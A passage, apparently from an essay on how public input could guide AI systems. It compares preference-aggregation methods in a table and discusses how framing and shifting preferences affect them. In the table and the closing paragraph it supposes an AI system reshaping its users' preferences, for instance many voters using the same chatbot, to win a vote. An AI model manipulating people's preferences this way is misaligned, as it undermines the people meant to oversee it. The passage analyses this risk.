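| Maximising summed welfare | Severe: it needs the strength of preferences as well as their order | Severe: it must compare earlier and later welfare | Severe: making people easier to please counts as a gain |
| Bargaining | Moderate: wording can change how people value a deal or its absence | Moderate: people may outgrow a binding deal | Moderate: the system can change what people will settle for |
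| Ordinary elections | Severe in close votes, less so after a vigorous campaign | Slight: elections recur | Moderate: rival campaigns can answer each other, but many voters may use the same chatbot |
| Norms agreed for a role | Moderate: drafting and agenda matter | Moderate: norms need renegotiating | Slight in daily use, greater at renewal |
| A non-negotiable floor | Slight, unless its authors rely on surveys | Slight, but the floor may become outdated | Slight, unless the system shapes its authors' views |

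The last row looks best partly because the approach needs so little input from people. A floor might forbid helping someone make a weapon, but it can't settle how warm a chatbot should sound or which language a company should improve first. If those decisions need public input, people's answers will be open to the same doubts.

Voting is particularly vulnerable to framing because an effect too small to change an average rating much can still reverse a close vote. Developers can reduce that risk by treating narrow results as undecided. That rule doesn't address the risk that a system changes its users' preferences, because such a system may win by a wide margin.
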